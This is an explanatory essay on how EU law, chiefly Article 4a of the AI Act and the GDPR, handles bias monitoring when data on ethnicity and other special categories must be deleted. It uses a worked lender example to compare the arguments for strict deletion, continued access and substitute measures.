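# Monitoring AI systems for bias when the data on protected attributes must be deleted

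## What bias monitoring measures and what the law requires to be deleted

Bias monitoring means checking whether an AI system in use treats groups of people unequally. A bank that scores loan applications with a model may compare approvals across ethnic groups. A hospital may compare how often a diagnostic tool misses a disease in men and in women. These comparisons require records of what the system did and of who belongs to which group. Records of group membership carry risks, since a list of people's ethnicity or religion can leak or be used for the discrimination it was meant to expose. European Union law therefore permits companies to use such data against bias only under tight conditions, which include deleting it.

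### Protected attributes and special categories

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025) lists six in the EU's non-discrimination directives: age, disability, gender, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation.

Data protection law uses a different list. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally bans processing "special categories" of personal data. The European Commission's list covers data about a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation, race or ethnicity, religion or philosophical convictions, politics, and membership of a trade union. It also covers genetic data, and biometric data when someone uses it to identify a person. Four of the six protected attributes are covered, with disability counted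 as health data, but sex and age are not. The list also includes categories outside the six, such as political opinions and trade union membership.

A lender can compare its treatment of men and women, or of young and old applicants, under the GDPR's ordinary rules. To compare ethnic groups, it needs an exception to the GDPR's ban on processing data about ethnicity. Explicit consent is one exception, but van Bekkum points out that organisations often cannot obtain valid consent because of the imbalance of power between them and the people they ask. Someone who needs a mortgage, for example, may find it hard to refuse the bank's request.

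Any figure for "group A" also depends on the choice of what to write in the ethnicity column. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that no single criterion determines ethnic origin. Some scholars want people to report their own ethnicity, others want fixed criteria, and van Bekkum knows of no settled practice.

### Why leaving the attribute out does not help

Building the model without ethnicity and never collecting it does not avoid these problems, because other columns carry much of the same information. Stanford's course book *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* describes the belief that a model with no race column cannot discriminate on race as the folk theory of fair machine learning.

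Suppose a lender's first model uses postal codes but not ethnicity. It approves 70% of applicants from the north of a city and 40% of those from the south. If 80% of group A and 30% of group B live in the north, the model approves 64% of group A (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40) and 49% of group B (0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 40). The lender did not choose this 15-point difference. It also cannot see the difference, because without a group column in its records it cannot calculate a separate approval rate for each group. The postal code is a proxy, which is information from which one can infer a protected attribute.

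Some proxies are harder to guess. Van Bekkum adapts an example from a real audit of the Dutch agency that pays student grants. The agency pays less to students who live with their parents, and it uses an AI system to identify students who may have registered a false address. In his version, the system relies on three factors: type of education, age, and distance from the parents' home. To learn whether these are proxies for ethnicity, the agency would have to collect data on its students' ethnicity and correlate each factor with it. It would then have to try to predict ethnicity from all three together, since factors that seem harmless individually may predict it in combination. Public statistics on ethnicity by postal code would probably not be enough, because they describe the general population rather than the students who receive grants. The auditors in the real case had no ethnicity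 data, so they tested for bias against groups outside the protected list. Van Bekkum thinks such a test can give a first impression but cannot settle whether a system disadvantages a particular ethnic group.

### Three subgroup gaps

The lender of the postal codes has since collected ethnicity data, found its 15-point difference and reworked the model. The corrected model approves 60% of applicants in group A and 58% in group B. A difference of this sort between two groups, in some stated measure, is a subgroup gap, and here it is 2 percentage points. (The lender built the model itself. In the terms of the EU's AI Act it is therefore both the provider, which develops a system and puts it into service, and the deployer, which uses it.)

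Bias monitoring can compare groups on more than approval. *The Fairness Field Guide* explains that most published definitions of fairness in machine learning relate three quantities: a person's group, the true outcome, and the system's decision or score. The three gaps that matter most here combine these quantities differently.

The approval-rate gap compares P(approved | group), the share of each group that gets a loan. It does not depend on who would have repaid the loan.

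The true-positive-rate gap is the difference between two groups in P(approved | would repay, group), the model's approval rate among applicants who would repay. A gap means that the model rejects creditworthy people in one group more often than creditworthy people in the other.

Calibration compares P(repays | score, group) across groups. If the model gives a hundred people in each group a 90% chance of repaying, about ninety in each group should repay. A calibration gap means the same score corresponds to a different risk in each group. For a system that outputs only yes or no, a rough equivalent is the share of approved applicants who repay.

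With invented figures for 1,000 applicants in each group, the corrected model might look like this:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 580 | |
| Would repay | 700 | 650 | |
| Would repay and approved | 560 | 520 | |
| Approval rate | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% | none |
| Share of approved who repay | 93.3% | 89.7% | 3.7 points |

The same decisions show a small gap, no gap or a somewhat larger one, depending on the measure. The lender cannot simply bring all three to zero. Suppose it makes the approval rates equal, at 60%, by approving 20 more people in group B. If all 20 would repay, the true-positive rate in group B rises to 83% and is no longer equal to group A's. If none would, the true-positive rates stay equal, but the gap in repayment among approved applicants grows from 3.7 points to 6.7. The *Field Guide* describes this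 as a general difficulty, since many definitions of fairness cannot hold at the same time. Anyone who calls a model "corrected" has therefore chosen a measure and a size of gap to accept.

### Which records the lender needs

To measure the gap in approval rates, the lender needs one row per application showing the applicant's group and the decision. It counts the applicants and approvals in each group, then calculates approval rates of 60% and 58%. It doesn't need names, incomes or scores, but it must be able to match each decision to the applicant's group. If it knew only that it had approved 1,180 of 2,000 applicants and that each group supplied 1,000 of them, it could not calculate either group's rate.

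The other two gaps also require the true outcome. Loans take years to run, so a lender learns whether an approved applicant repaid long after the decision. It never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A real lender therefore does not have the table's figures of 700 and 650, and can only estimate a true-positive rate. It can check repayment among the people it approved, but only later, and only if it still holds each borrower's ethnicity or can obtain it again. The approval-rate gap is the only one of the three measures that a lender can compute on the day it decides, which makes it a good running example but not necessarily the most important measure.

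### The deletion condition

The deletion rule is now in Article 4a of the AI Act, inserted by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Whoever processes special-category data to detect and correct bias must delete it "once the bias has been corrected" or when its retention period ends, "whichever comes first". If the lender sets a twelve-month retention period and corrects its model in the fourth month, it must delete the ethnicity data that month. If it has not corrected the model after twelve months, it must delete the data anyway. Article 4a does not set the length of the retention period. The provider chooses it, but in van Bekkum's reading it can be no longer than strictly necessary.

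Five other conditions stand beside this one. Put in terms of the lender, they are:

- It may use ethnicity data only if other data would not do the job effectively. Other data includes anonymised records and synthetic ones, which are artificial records made to resemble real ones.
- It must set technical limits on re-use and apply state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
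- It must control and document access, and only authorised people under a duty of confidentiality may have it.
- It may not send the data to other parties or let them see it.
- It must write down why it needed this data to find and correct the bias, and why other data could not have served.

All of these are subject to a general test that the processing must be exceptional and "strictly necessary". Van Bekkum interprets "strictly necessary" using the Court of Justice's case law, where it means roughly the least intrusive measure that still achieves the aim. He suggests that a provider might test a sample instead of its full dataset, and notes that the risk of a breach grows the longer the provider keeps the data.

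The GDPR also applies alongside Article 4a. Its storage limitation principle already forbids keeping data in a form that identifies people for longer than the purpose requires, and van Bekkum regards the deletion condition as close to a restatement of that principle. Unlike the principle, the condition specifies that the permission ends when the bias is corrected. The condition does not cover sex and age, so for them the lender has only the general principle to observe. The AI Act does not define bias, as van Bekkum observes, and Article 4a gives no figure below which a gap counts as corrected, so whether 60% and 58% are close enough is a question of interpretation.

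### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

The six conditions in Article 4a were already in Article 10(5) of the AI Act when the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but only providers of high-risk AI systems could rely on that provision. High-risk systems are those used in listed fields, such as employment, education, policing and essential services (including credit scoring), and those in certain regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, three days after its publication, and replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a. The European Commission's consolidated *Article 10* now marks paragraph 5 as no longer present.

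Article 4a keeps the conditions nearly word for word but extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. It does not oblige any of these to look for bias. A Dutch case suggests why the wider permission might be useful. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that the dating app Breeze was both allowed and required to adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. Dating apps are not on the high-risk list, so, as van Bekkum notes, the developer had a duty to remove the bias but no permission under Article 10(5) to use the data for that purpose.

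However, EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of the European Digital Rights network, Amnesty International and other civil-society groups, warns that the extension could make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. The groups add that most of the Act's requirements don't apply to systems outside the high-risk class, so authorities will find it harder to notice misuse.

Our lender may already use ethnicity data to look for bias, but the AI Act does not yet oblige it to. Article 10(2) requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases and to take measures against those they find. The Omnibus postponed this and the other main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed fields, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until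 someone significantly changes their design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Non-discrimination law binds the lender whether or not these duties apply.

Once the high-risk duties apply, the European Commission's consolidated *Article 72* requires providers to carry out post-market monitoring. They must collect, document and analyse data on the performance of high-risk systems "throughout their lifetime", so that they can evaluate whether the systems still meet the Act's requirements, including the rules on bias in Article 10. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

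Suppose the lender corrects its model in March, records a gap of 2 points and deletes the ethnicity data. In April, each new application gets a score and a decision, and some will eventually have a repayment history, but the lender has no record of the applicants' ethnicity. The gap may have changed since March. The lender must keep monitoring the model for as long as it is in use, but it has deleted the only data that showed the gap.

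## Three views on deletion and continuing oversight

There are three main answers to the lender's difficulty in April. Supporters of strict deletion say the lender must accept its position, because deletion is a condition of using data that the law otherwise bans. Those who favour continued access think the rule is at fault, because bias can return and nobody will see it without the attribute. Supporters of substitution see no real conflict, because monitoring requires totals for each group, not a list of who belongs to which.

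Data protection authorities and campaign groups argue openly for something close to strict deletion. No single body makes the whole case for continued access. Equality bodies, a legal scholar and a research team that includes staff of a hiring platform supply its premises, and none of them asks for a permanent store of sensitive data. Advocates of substitution defend particular methods rather than the general claim.

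### Strict deletion

*EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) assessed the Omnibus in January 2026, when it was still a proposal. The opinion comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. Both bodies supported the wider permission in principle, but held that exceptions to the ban on processing special categories must be narrow. Outside the high-risk class, they wanted the law to define the permitted cases clearly and limit them to biases serious enough to justify using such data. Their stated reason was "to avoid potential abuse".

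The EDPB and EDPS also objected that the Commission's draft of Article 4a allowed processing that was "necessary", whereas Article 10(5) had required it to be "strictly necessary". They asked for the old standard back, and the final text has it. They do not discuss the deletion condition itself, but the word "strictly" matters for deletion. A lender might argue that keeping its ethnicity data between tests is necessary because collecting the data again next year would be slow and expensive. It would be much harder to argue that this is strictly necessary, since the lender would be storing the data without using it for most of the year.

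Deletion also helps make the permission lawful. As van Bekkum explains, the GDPR allows this kind of exception only if the law it is based on is proportionate, respects the essence of the right to data protection and contains specific safeguards. Recital 9 of the Omnibus describes the conditions carried over from Article 10(5) as the way to comply with the GDPR. Lawmakers who wanted to drop the deletion condition would therefore have to show that the other safeguards were enough.

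Several campaign groups go further than the authorities and oppose the wider permission. In *AI Omnibus* (ECNL, 2026), the European Center for Not-for-profit Law argues that the permission defies the principles of data minimisation, necessity and proportionality, and that sensitive data is only one of many means of fighting algorithmic discrimination. EDRi and its partners list deletion among the requirements that should keep the use of such data in AI development exceptional. They also doubt pseudonymisation, another of the safeguards, citing recent research in which AI tools easily re-identified pseudonymised data. If pseudonymisation is weak, protecting the data depends more on deleting it.

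Some of the people whom the data describes also object. In a briefing on the Omnibus, the European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) agrees that developers must find and correct bias against disabled people. But it objects that Article 4a lets organisations use disability data for this without consent, and in practice leaves them to judge when they need it, how much they need and whether they have kept within the limits. EDF gives the example of AI for sign language, where the data may include a person's face, movements and signing style. It fears "turning inclusion into extraction", with disabled people supplying the data and carrying the risks while others own the product. It also reports that more than 80 children's rights, family and mental health organisations and experts asked lawmakers to exclude children's data from Article 4a, but the final article does not exclude it.

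In 2024 IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published an article on the arguments for and against an exception for bias testing. The arguments it lists against the exception include that storing sensitive data always carries risks, that storage alone can lead to further stigma and discrimination, and that organisations could abuse the exception.

The most serious examples come from state records. Before the Second World War, Dutch municipalities recorded residents' religion for routine administration. The German occupiers used these registers, together with a compulsory registration of Jews in 1941, to find people for deportation, and they murdered about three quarters of the country's Jews. In March 1943 resistance members set fire to the Amsterdam registry to destroy its cards, but most of the cards survived. In Rwanda, identity cards dating from Belgian rule stated whether the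 holder was Hutu, Tutsi or Twa. During the 1994 genocide, killers at roadblocks used the cards to pick out Tutsi.

A lender's table of 2,000 applicants is much smaller and less dangerous than a national register. But the people who used the register to do harm were not the people who had collected the data, and the same could happen with the lender's table. Passwords and access rules protect a file against outsiders and careless staff, but they offer little protection against a new owner or government that takes over both the file and its passwords. Deletion protects against that as well, if it happens in time.

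Even so, the deletion condition depends on the company that holds the data. EDF warns that a ban on re-use is not enough if no one checks whether organisations obey it, and the same is true of a duty to delete. A lender that wanted to keep the data could set a long retention period and be slow to say that the bias had been corrected.

### Continued access

Processing sensitive data creates risks for the people in the dataset. But the EDPB and EDPS concede that any bias left by a failed or inadequate correction may pose a wider risk to the people the system processes once it is on the market, and even to society as a whole. The case for continued access can start from this concession. The lender's test involved 2,000 applicants, and the lender may use its model to assess many times that number. The same comparison applies if the correction works in March and stops working in October.

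*How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Equinet, 2025), a guide from the European network of equality bodies, calls it essential to assess bias across a system's whole lifecycle, because bias can emerge or grow while the system is in use. Equality bodies are the public authorities that support victims of discrimination. Feedback is one way bias can persist or grow. Suppose the lender's model wrongly rejects reliable borrowers in group B. Training a later version on repayment records will not correct the mistake, because rejected applicants have none. A test before deployment cannot catch this effect, because it arises from the system's use. Article 4a alludes to the danger when it permits processing, for deployers and for systems outside the high-risk class, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations".

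Applicants' complaints are unlikely to reveal the problem. Equinet points out that victims of automated discrimination may not realise it has happened, since they have little chance to compare their treatment with other people's. A rejected applicant in group B sees only their own rejection. The evidence is in each group's rates, and van Bekkum insists that a developer needs ethnicity data to calculate them.

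In cases of indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking rule puts one group at a disadvantage, the Court of Justice also prefers to compare rates, meaning the proportion of each group that the rule affects. If the claimant shows a disproportionate disadvantage, the burden of proof moves to the other side, which may then try to justify the rule. A lender without current group records cannot supply these figures to a claimant or use them in its own defence.

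It is also hard to tell when bias has been "corrected", because European courts have rarely set a numerical threshold for discrimination. They instead use phrases such as "considerably more" and "far greater number", which Equinet thinks are difficult if not impossible to turn into figures. And a company corrects bias only between the groups it thought to compare. A disadvantage for Black women, for example, may not show up in figures for all women or all Black applicants. Equality bodies that find a company's tests too narrow can ask the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act, for further tests on other groups. If the lender has deleted its ethnicity column by then, it can compare women with men but cannot look separately at women in group B.

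Companies face the same obstacle. In *Co-designing for Compliance*, He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) describe a "fundamental tension" between the duty to monitor hiring systems and the limits on access to sensitive attributes. Several of them work at InfoJobs, a job platform in Spain. The team built a trial monitoring system on the platform's production data using only age and gender, which are outside the special categories and which some candidates had already volunteered. They accepted narrower coverage to gain legal certainty. The monitor worked, but it could not show whether the platform's system treated ethnic groups differently.

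None of this is a demand for permanent storage. Equinet and ENNHRI, the network of national human rights institutions, came closest to addressing the question in a joint statement of March 2026. The Dutch human rights institute forwarded the statement to the Senate of the Netherlands with its own submission, *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, 2026). The two networks generally supported the wider permission but wanted to keep the requirement of strict necessity. They wrote that collecting sensitive data in advance, during development, and collecting it afterwards, for supervision or auditing, may both be legitimate under robust safeguards, but that the justifications differ.

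That distinction suggests a moderate form of continued access, in which a company or supervisor may obtain the attribute again whenever there is reason to check. This is easier to defend than storing the data continuously. Defenders of strict deletion can object that data stored unused between two checks is not strictly necessary, but that objection does not apply to a lender that deletes the data in March and collects it again in October.

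### Substitution

Once the lender has counted the applicants and approvals in each group, it no longer needs to know any individual applicant's ethnicity. To monitor the model, it needs new counts from time to time, and it may be able to get them without a lasting, readable record of anyone's ethnicity.

The lender could infer group membership from surnames and addresses. It could split the attribute into coded parts shared with an independent body, so that neither can read it alone, and compute the totals from those parts. It could keep the March statistics, or synthetic records based on the March data, as a baseline. Or it could ask a small new sample of applicants for the attribute, count the answers, and delete them too.

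He and colleagues argue for splitting candidates' answers into coded parts. An independent body asks candidates for their attributes, splits each answer in two, passes one part to the hiring company and deletes the original immediately. Deletion therefore comes at the start of monitoring, not the end. Candidates answer only after they know the outcome of their application, and the company cannot tell who declined. This addresses much of EDF's complaint, because people can refuse and the company never sees what they answered.

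Article 4a gives substitution some legal support because it allows special-category data only as a last resort. A lender that can monitor for bias effectively with other data is not allowed to use the real attribute. Each substitute that works weakens the legal case for continued access, so defenders of strict deletion have good reason to hope that substitutes succeed.

It is unclear how many substitutes for stored sensitive data there will be. Van Bekkum discusses researchers who claim to correct bias using generated proxies instead of sensitive data, and thinks they would probably still need sensitive data to check that the proxies were right. If so, someone must use the real attribute before a proxy can replace it, and perhaps again after the population changes. EDF warns that synthetic data may reproduce the biases, gaps and wrong assumptions of real data. Fresh samples depend on people's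 willingness to answer. IAPP's article expected many users of a Dutch dating app to refuse, which would probably leave the company with an unrepresentative sample.

Defenders of strict deletion may also suspect that some substitutes for the deleted data still amount to registers of protected attributes. A persecutor can use a file of inferred ethnicities even if a tenth of the entries are wrong. Splitting the data into coded parts kept by two holders is safer, but He and colleagues assume that the holders do not collude. A government with power over both could reconstruct the register.

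### Findings that would move each side

Much of the dispute depends on whether and when gaps return after a correction. If corrected systems mostly stayed corrected for years, deletion would do little harm and the case for continued access would lose its main premise. If gaps often return, defenders of strict deletion would have to accept either repeated measurement or unequal treatment that nobody can see. If gaps reappear mainly when a provider updates its model, the lender would know in advance when to test and could collect data for each test, which is compatible with deletion. The case for keeping some permanent means of measurement is stronger if gaps open unpredictably because the applicants have changed.

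The views also differ on whether the law allows the lender to use ethnicity data again after the first correction. If a new suspicion of bias allows the lender to do so, the law already provides most of what the equality bodies want, and advocates of continued access would have little reason to oppose the deletion condition. Campaign groups might then worry that a company could collect, delete and collect again so often that it held the data almost all the time. It is also unclear whether the permission covers deployed systems at all. Writing before lawmakers had settled the final text, He and colleagues think it covers only the data for training, validating and testing a model, and not the monitoring of its outputs. Equinet and ENNHRI read the proposal as covering both development and deployment. On the narrower reading, a company would need valid consent or some other legal basis to use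 special-category data for monitoring, and those who want continued access would have to seek a change in the law.

Whether substitutes are accurate enough depends on the size of the gap someone wants to find. A method that reliably detects the 15-point gap of the lender's first model may be useless for telling 2 points from 6. Even with the true attribute and 1,000 applicants in each group, chance alone puts a margin of about 4 points either way on the corrected model's 2-point gap, so it would be unfair to demand more precision from a substitute. If substitutes came close to that standard in real deployments, advocates of continued access should give up their claim to the attribute itself. If substitutes regularly missed gaps of 10 points, or reported gaps that did not exist, they would not work as a general solution. Strict deletion would then require the lender to collect ethnicity data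 again or monitor without it.

It is quite possible that a substitute for ethnicity data would be accurate enough to signal a gap but not to confirm one. If it showed a gap of 8 points, the lender would need real ethnicity data to find out whether the gap existed and to correct it, and could proceed only if the law let it use such data a second time.

Some of the disagreement does not depend on these findings. EDF objects to organisations using disability data without giving people a meaningful choice, and greater accuracy does not resolve that objection. The substitutes differ widely in the choice they give people. In He and colleagues' design, every candidate is asked and can refuse, whereas a lender can infer ethnicity from surnames without asking anyone.

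## Does the law allow the data to be used again after the first correction?

Article 4a neither limits a company to one round of bias testing nor expressly allows a second. The better reading is that a newly suspected bias can justify starting again. The company would collect new data, use it and delete it, as it did the first time. This reading may not help a company that wants to check a model already in use, because the permission may cover only the data a provider uses to build and test a model.

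### Which bias, and when it counts as corrected

The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* requires the data to be deleted once "the bias" has been corrected. Our lender's first test showed a 15-point gap in approval rates. If "the bias" means that gap alone, the lender must delete its ethnicity data once it closes the gap. If it means every bias the lender set out to look for, the lender may keep the data while it also checks true-positive rates, calibration and the treatment of women in group B.

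The wider meaning makes more practical sense. Under the narrow one, the lender would have to delete the data after closing the first gap, then ask the same 2,000 people for their ethnicity again before it could examine the second. But the wider meaning needs a limit, since a lender that looked for "any unfair treatment" would never finish. Van Bekkum concludes from the Court of Justice's case law on strict necessity that a provider must specify which biases it is looking for and how it will use the data to remove them. In 2014, for example, the Court struck down an EU directive on storing telephone and internet records because its rules did not limit the storage to what was strictly necessary. Under Van Bekkum's reading, the lender would list the biases before it starts, and that list would determine when the work is done.

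It is harder to say when a bias is "corrected". The permission for providers of high-risk systems refers to Article 10(2)(g), which requires "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" biases. Van Bekkum equates correcting a bias with taking these measures. But mitigating a bias only means reducing it, so a lender that cut its gap from 15 points to 6 would have mitigated the bias and might claim to have corrected it.

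The bias is best treated as corrected when a test shows that the lender's change to the model has worked. The change alone cannot count as correction, because the lender needs the ethnicity data to find out whether it worked. If correction also required the gap to stay small in use for some time, the lender could hold the data for as long as it used the model, and the deletion condition would have almost no effect. The lender's test in March shows that it has corrected the bias for the applicants it tested. It must then delete the data, although nobody knows how the model will treat later applicants. *Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (Bringas Colmenarejo, Nannini and colleagues, 2022) points out that most formal definitions of fairness assume a static situation.

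If a test finds no bias, there is nothing to correct, and on a literal reading the lender could keep the data until the retention period ended. To close this gap, Poland proposed a third trigger for deletion, "once the data are no longer necessary for the stated purpose". The proposal appears in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a compilation of governments' remarks on a draft of the Omnibus. The final text does not include it, but this probably makes little difference, because the GDPR's storage limitation principle already requires deletion at that point.

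### Who decides, and what a long retention period achieves

The lender initially decides when the bias has been corrected. It chooses the measure, the gap it will accept and the retention period, and Article 4a does not require anyone's approval. The lender must record why it needed the data, but not when it considered the bias corrected. A careful lender would record that anyway, since under the GDPR it should be able to prove that it deleted the data on time.

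According to the EDPB and EDPS, data protection authorities are "first and foremost" responsible for supervising the use of data under Article 4a. Market surveillance authorities enforce the AI Act as a whole, but Austria wanted to exclude them from supervising this article. The Council of the EU's compilation records Austria's objection that a permission to process personal data does not belong in a product safety law. Austria also warned that customs officers might make random checks on practically all software. It proposed that member states supervise the article under the GDPR's framework instead, but the final text has no such clause. A lender could therefore have to justify to one authority why it still holds ethnicity data after the first correction, and explain to another how it knows that its model is fair.

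Because of the words "whichever comes first", a long retention period matters only if the correction is slow or fails. Some biases are hard for a company to correct. Van Bekkum discusses the dating app Breeze, where the bias may have come from the mix of users. An advertising campaign to attract people from under-represented ethnic groups might have helped more than changing the data. A company in that position might want to keep its data for years, but it would have to show that correcting the bias strictly required this.

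The retention period can also be too short. If it ends while the lender is still working on the model, the lender can finish only if the law lets it collect the data again.

### One round or several

The best argument for a single round comes from the drafting history. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act allowed providers to process special-category data for "bias monitoring, detection and correction" and did not specifically require them to delete the data. The final Act dropped the word "monitoring" and added the list of conditions, including deletion. Van Bekkum thinks legislators dropped the word deliberately, to prevent providers from processing sensitive data continuously throughout a system's life.

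He infers this from the wording and the strict necessity test, and cites no statement by the negotiators. Even if he is right, the history counts against continuous processing, which differs from repeated processing. A lender that collects ethnicity data each October and deletes it by the end of November processes it repeatedly but not continuously, because it holds none for ten months of the year.

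The wording of Article 4a suggests that repeated use is allowed. It ties deletion to a particular bias rather than to the system, and it sets no limit on the number of biases a company may investigate. It permits companies to use the data to detect bias as well as to correct it, so a company does not have to prove that a bias exists before collecting the data. Each round would have to meet all the conditions again, including the rule that special-category data may be used only as a last resort.

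The argument for using the data again is stronger when the model is updated. Suppose the lender retrains its model in October on two more years of applications. Once the high-risk duties apply, Article 10(2) will require it to examine the new training, validation and testing data for bias. If the permission had expired in March, the lender would have a duty it might be unable to perform. Van Bekkum accepts a similar argument. He describes an insurance company that adapts a large AI firm's system to its own customers. If that makes the insurer a provider, he thinks it may have to remove bias from the data it used and may rely on the exception to do so, whether or not the original developer had already done the same.

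Article 43(4) of the AI Act lends some support to the same conclusion. After any "substantial modification", a high-risk system must undergo a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The new assessment covers the rules on bias in Article 10. But if a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications. A provider that plans monthly retraining from the start may therefore not need a new assessment, although it still has new training data to examine.

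So a lender with an updated model has a good case for a second round even if the permission covers only datasets. A lender that has not changed its model has a weaker case, because it has no new training data and its only reason to test is that the applicants may have changed.

Such a lender would also need a reason to suspect bias, and Article 4a does not specify how strong the suspicion must be. A run of complaints or a sudden fall in approvals in one district would probably be enough. A test every October without any particular suspicion is harder to reconcile with the requirement that the processing be exceptional, but the Act also requires regular review of the risks of high-risk systems. A yearly test on a small sample would be much easier to defend than a monthly test of every applicant.

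The lender can start again with new data more easily than it can justify keeping the March data for a new purpose. Van Bekkum notes that under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, a provider must delete the data when it has finished removing bias, unless it has another compatible purpose. But the deletion condition in Article 4a contains no such exception, and another condition requires technical limits on re-use. A new purpose would also need its own exception to the ban on processing ethnicity data.

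### Whether the permission covers systems in use

Van Bekkum concludes, as do He and colleagues, that Article 10(5), the predecessor of Article 4a, covered only training, validation and testing data. They reason that Article 10(5) let providers process special-category data to detect and correct bias "in accordance with" Article 10(2)(f) and (g), which deal only with those three kinds of dataset. In van Bekkum's view, a provider may not collect ethnicity data to look for bias in the model itself, or for bias that arises because a customer uses the model in a setting it was not designed for.

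The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has, if anything, strengthened this argument for providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a(1) repeats the cross-reference, and the Omnibus rewrote Article 10(1) to list Article 4a(1) among the criteria that training, validation and testing datasets must meet.

Article 4a(2) covers deployers of high-risk systems and both providers and deployers of other systems. The final version has its own statement of purpose and no longer refers to Article 10(2) or to datasets. It permits processing that is strictly necessary to find and correct biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The Commission's draft merely applied paragraph 1 to these groups, for "the purposes set out therein". That wording supported the conclusion He and colleagues drew from the proposal, that the new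 permission would also be limited to datasets.

It would also be strange to give deployers a permission that covers only training data. A typical deployer buys a finished system and never sees its training data, and a deployer that substantially retrains the system may become a provider. In recital 9, the European Parliament and Council justify the extension by saying that bias can also result from "the actions of the deployers". A bank could cause such bias by using a credit-scoring system on a group of customers for whom it was not designed, and examining the original training data might not reveal it.

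The mention of outputs that "influence inputs for future operations" fits the feedback from our lender's rejections well, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the legislators copied the phrase from Article 10(2)(f), where it concerns datasets. The EDPB and EDPS also wanted paragraph 2 to be "similarly limited" to the biases in Article 10(2)(f) and (g), although they seem to have been thinking of the kinds of harm rather than the kinds of data. On balance, paragraph 2 probably allows a deployer to test a system's decisions in use, but a company that relied on this reading would be taking a legal risk.

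If this reading is right, our lender can rely on paragraph 2 because it is a deployer as well as a provider. A software company that sells a credit-scoring model to fifty banks is only a provider of a high-risk system, which paragraph 2 does not cover. It could use ethnicity data to examine its datasets, but not to check the model's results for the banks' applicants. The developer of a dating app, which is not a high-risk system, would have more freedom.

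### Duties to monitor without the data to do it

The software company also has the heavier duties. Article 9 will require it to run and regularly review a risk management system throughout the product's life, taking account of the findings of post-market monitoring. Article 72 requires that monitoring, and He et al. consider checks for discriminatory outputs to be part of it. If the system continues to learn after its release, Article 15(4) also requires the company to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

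The banks' duties are lighter. Article 26(5) requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them on the basis of the provider's instructions for use. On the reading above, duties and permissions are distributed as follows:

| | Duty to monitor the system in use | What it may examine with special-category data |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Yes, throughout the system's life | Training, validation and testing data |
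| Deployer of a high-risk system | As the instructions for use require | Probably decisions in use as well |
| Provider or deployer of another system | None under these articles | Probably decisions in use as well |

So the company with the main duty to monitor has the narrowest permission. Cooperation could help, since providers are expected to use data from deployers under Article 72. But anyone who relies on Article 4a may not pass special-category data to other parties. A bank could test its own decisions and send the software company only the approval rate for each group, if the groups were large enough that the figures revealed nothing about any individual. Van Bekkum considers cooperation between providers and deployers essential when they are separate companies, and criticises the Act for not requiring deployers to help remove bias.

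A court is unlikely to read the duty to monitor in Article 72 as allowing providers to use whatever data the monitoring needs. The article sets out a general duty to collect "relevant data" and contains none of the specific safeguards that the GDPR requires of a law that makes an exception to the ban. The legislators also could have added an exception when they rewrote the permission in 2026, but did not. Providers can still meet part of the duty by comparing groups by sex and age.

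### What the GDPR allows

Article 4a of the AI Act lifts the GDPR's ban on using special-category data, but a company also needs a lawful basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, as it does for any use of personal data. Van Bekkum thinks the most plausible basis for providers is a legal obligation, since Article 10(2) of the AI Act requires them to examine their datasets for bias.

That basis is not available under Article 4a(2), because that provision creates no obligation. The EDPB and EDPS warned that the word "may" in the Commission's draft would cause legal uncertainty, and asked the legislators to state clearly whether they meant to extend the duty to everyone. The final text makes clear that they did not. A private deployer will therefore probably have to rely on its "legitimate interests". Van Bekkum accepts that preventing discrimination is a legitimate interest, but people must be told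 about the processing and have a chance to object. If many people in one group object, the remaining sample may no longer represent that group. Public authorities could instead rely on a task in the public interest.

A company that cannot use Article 4a at all needs a different exception to the ban. In practice, explicit consent is the only one left, because most of the others that might apply require a further EU or national law, and van Bekkum knew of no suitable national law in early 2025.

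Consent is weakest as a legal basis in settings such as hiring, where bias testing may matter most. A job candidate may fear that a refusal will count against them, and He and colleagues conclude from EDPB guidance that an employer generally cannot rely on consent to collect ethnicity data for monitoring. They intend the trusted third party in their design to solve this legal problem as well as the technical one, because candidates give their consent to the third party rather than the employer. They present this as a proposal that needs official guidance, and they leave open who could act as the third party and how often monitoring should happen.

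A lender could use the same arrangement. Applicants who have just received or been refused a loan have less to fear from an independent body than from the bank. But they may withdraw consent at any time, and those who consent may differ from those who don't.

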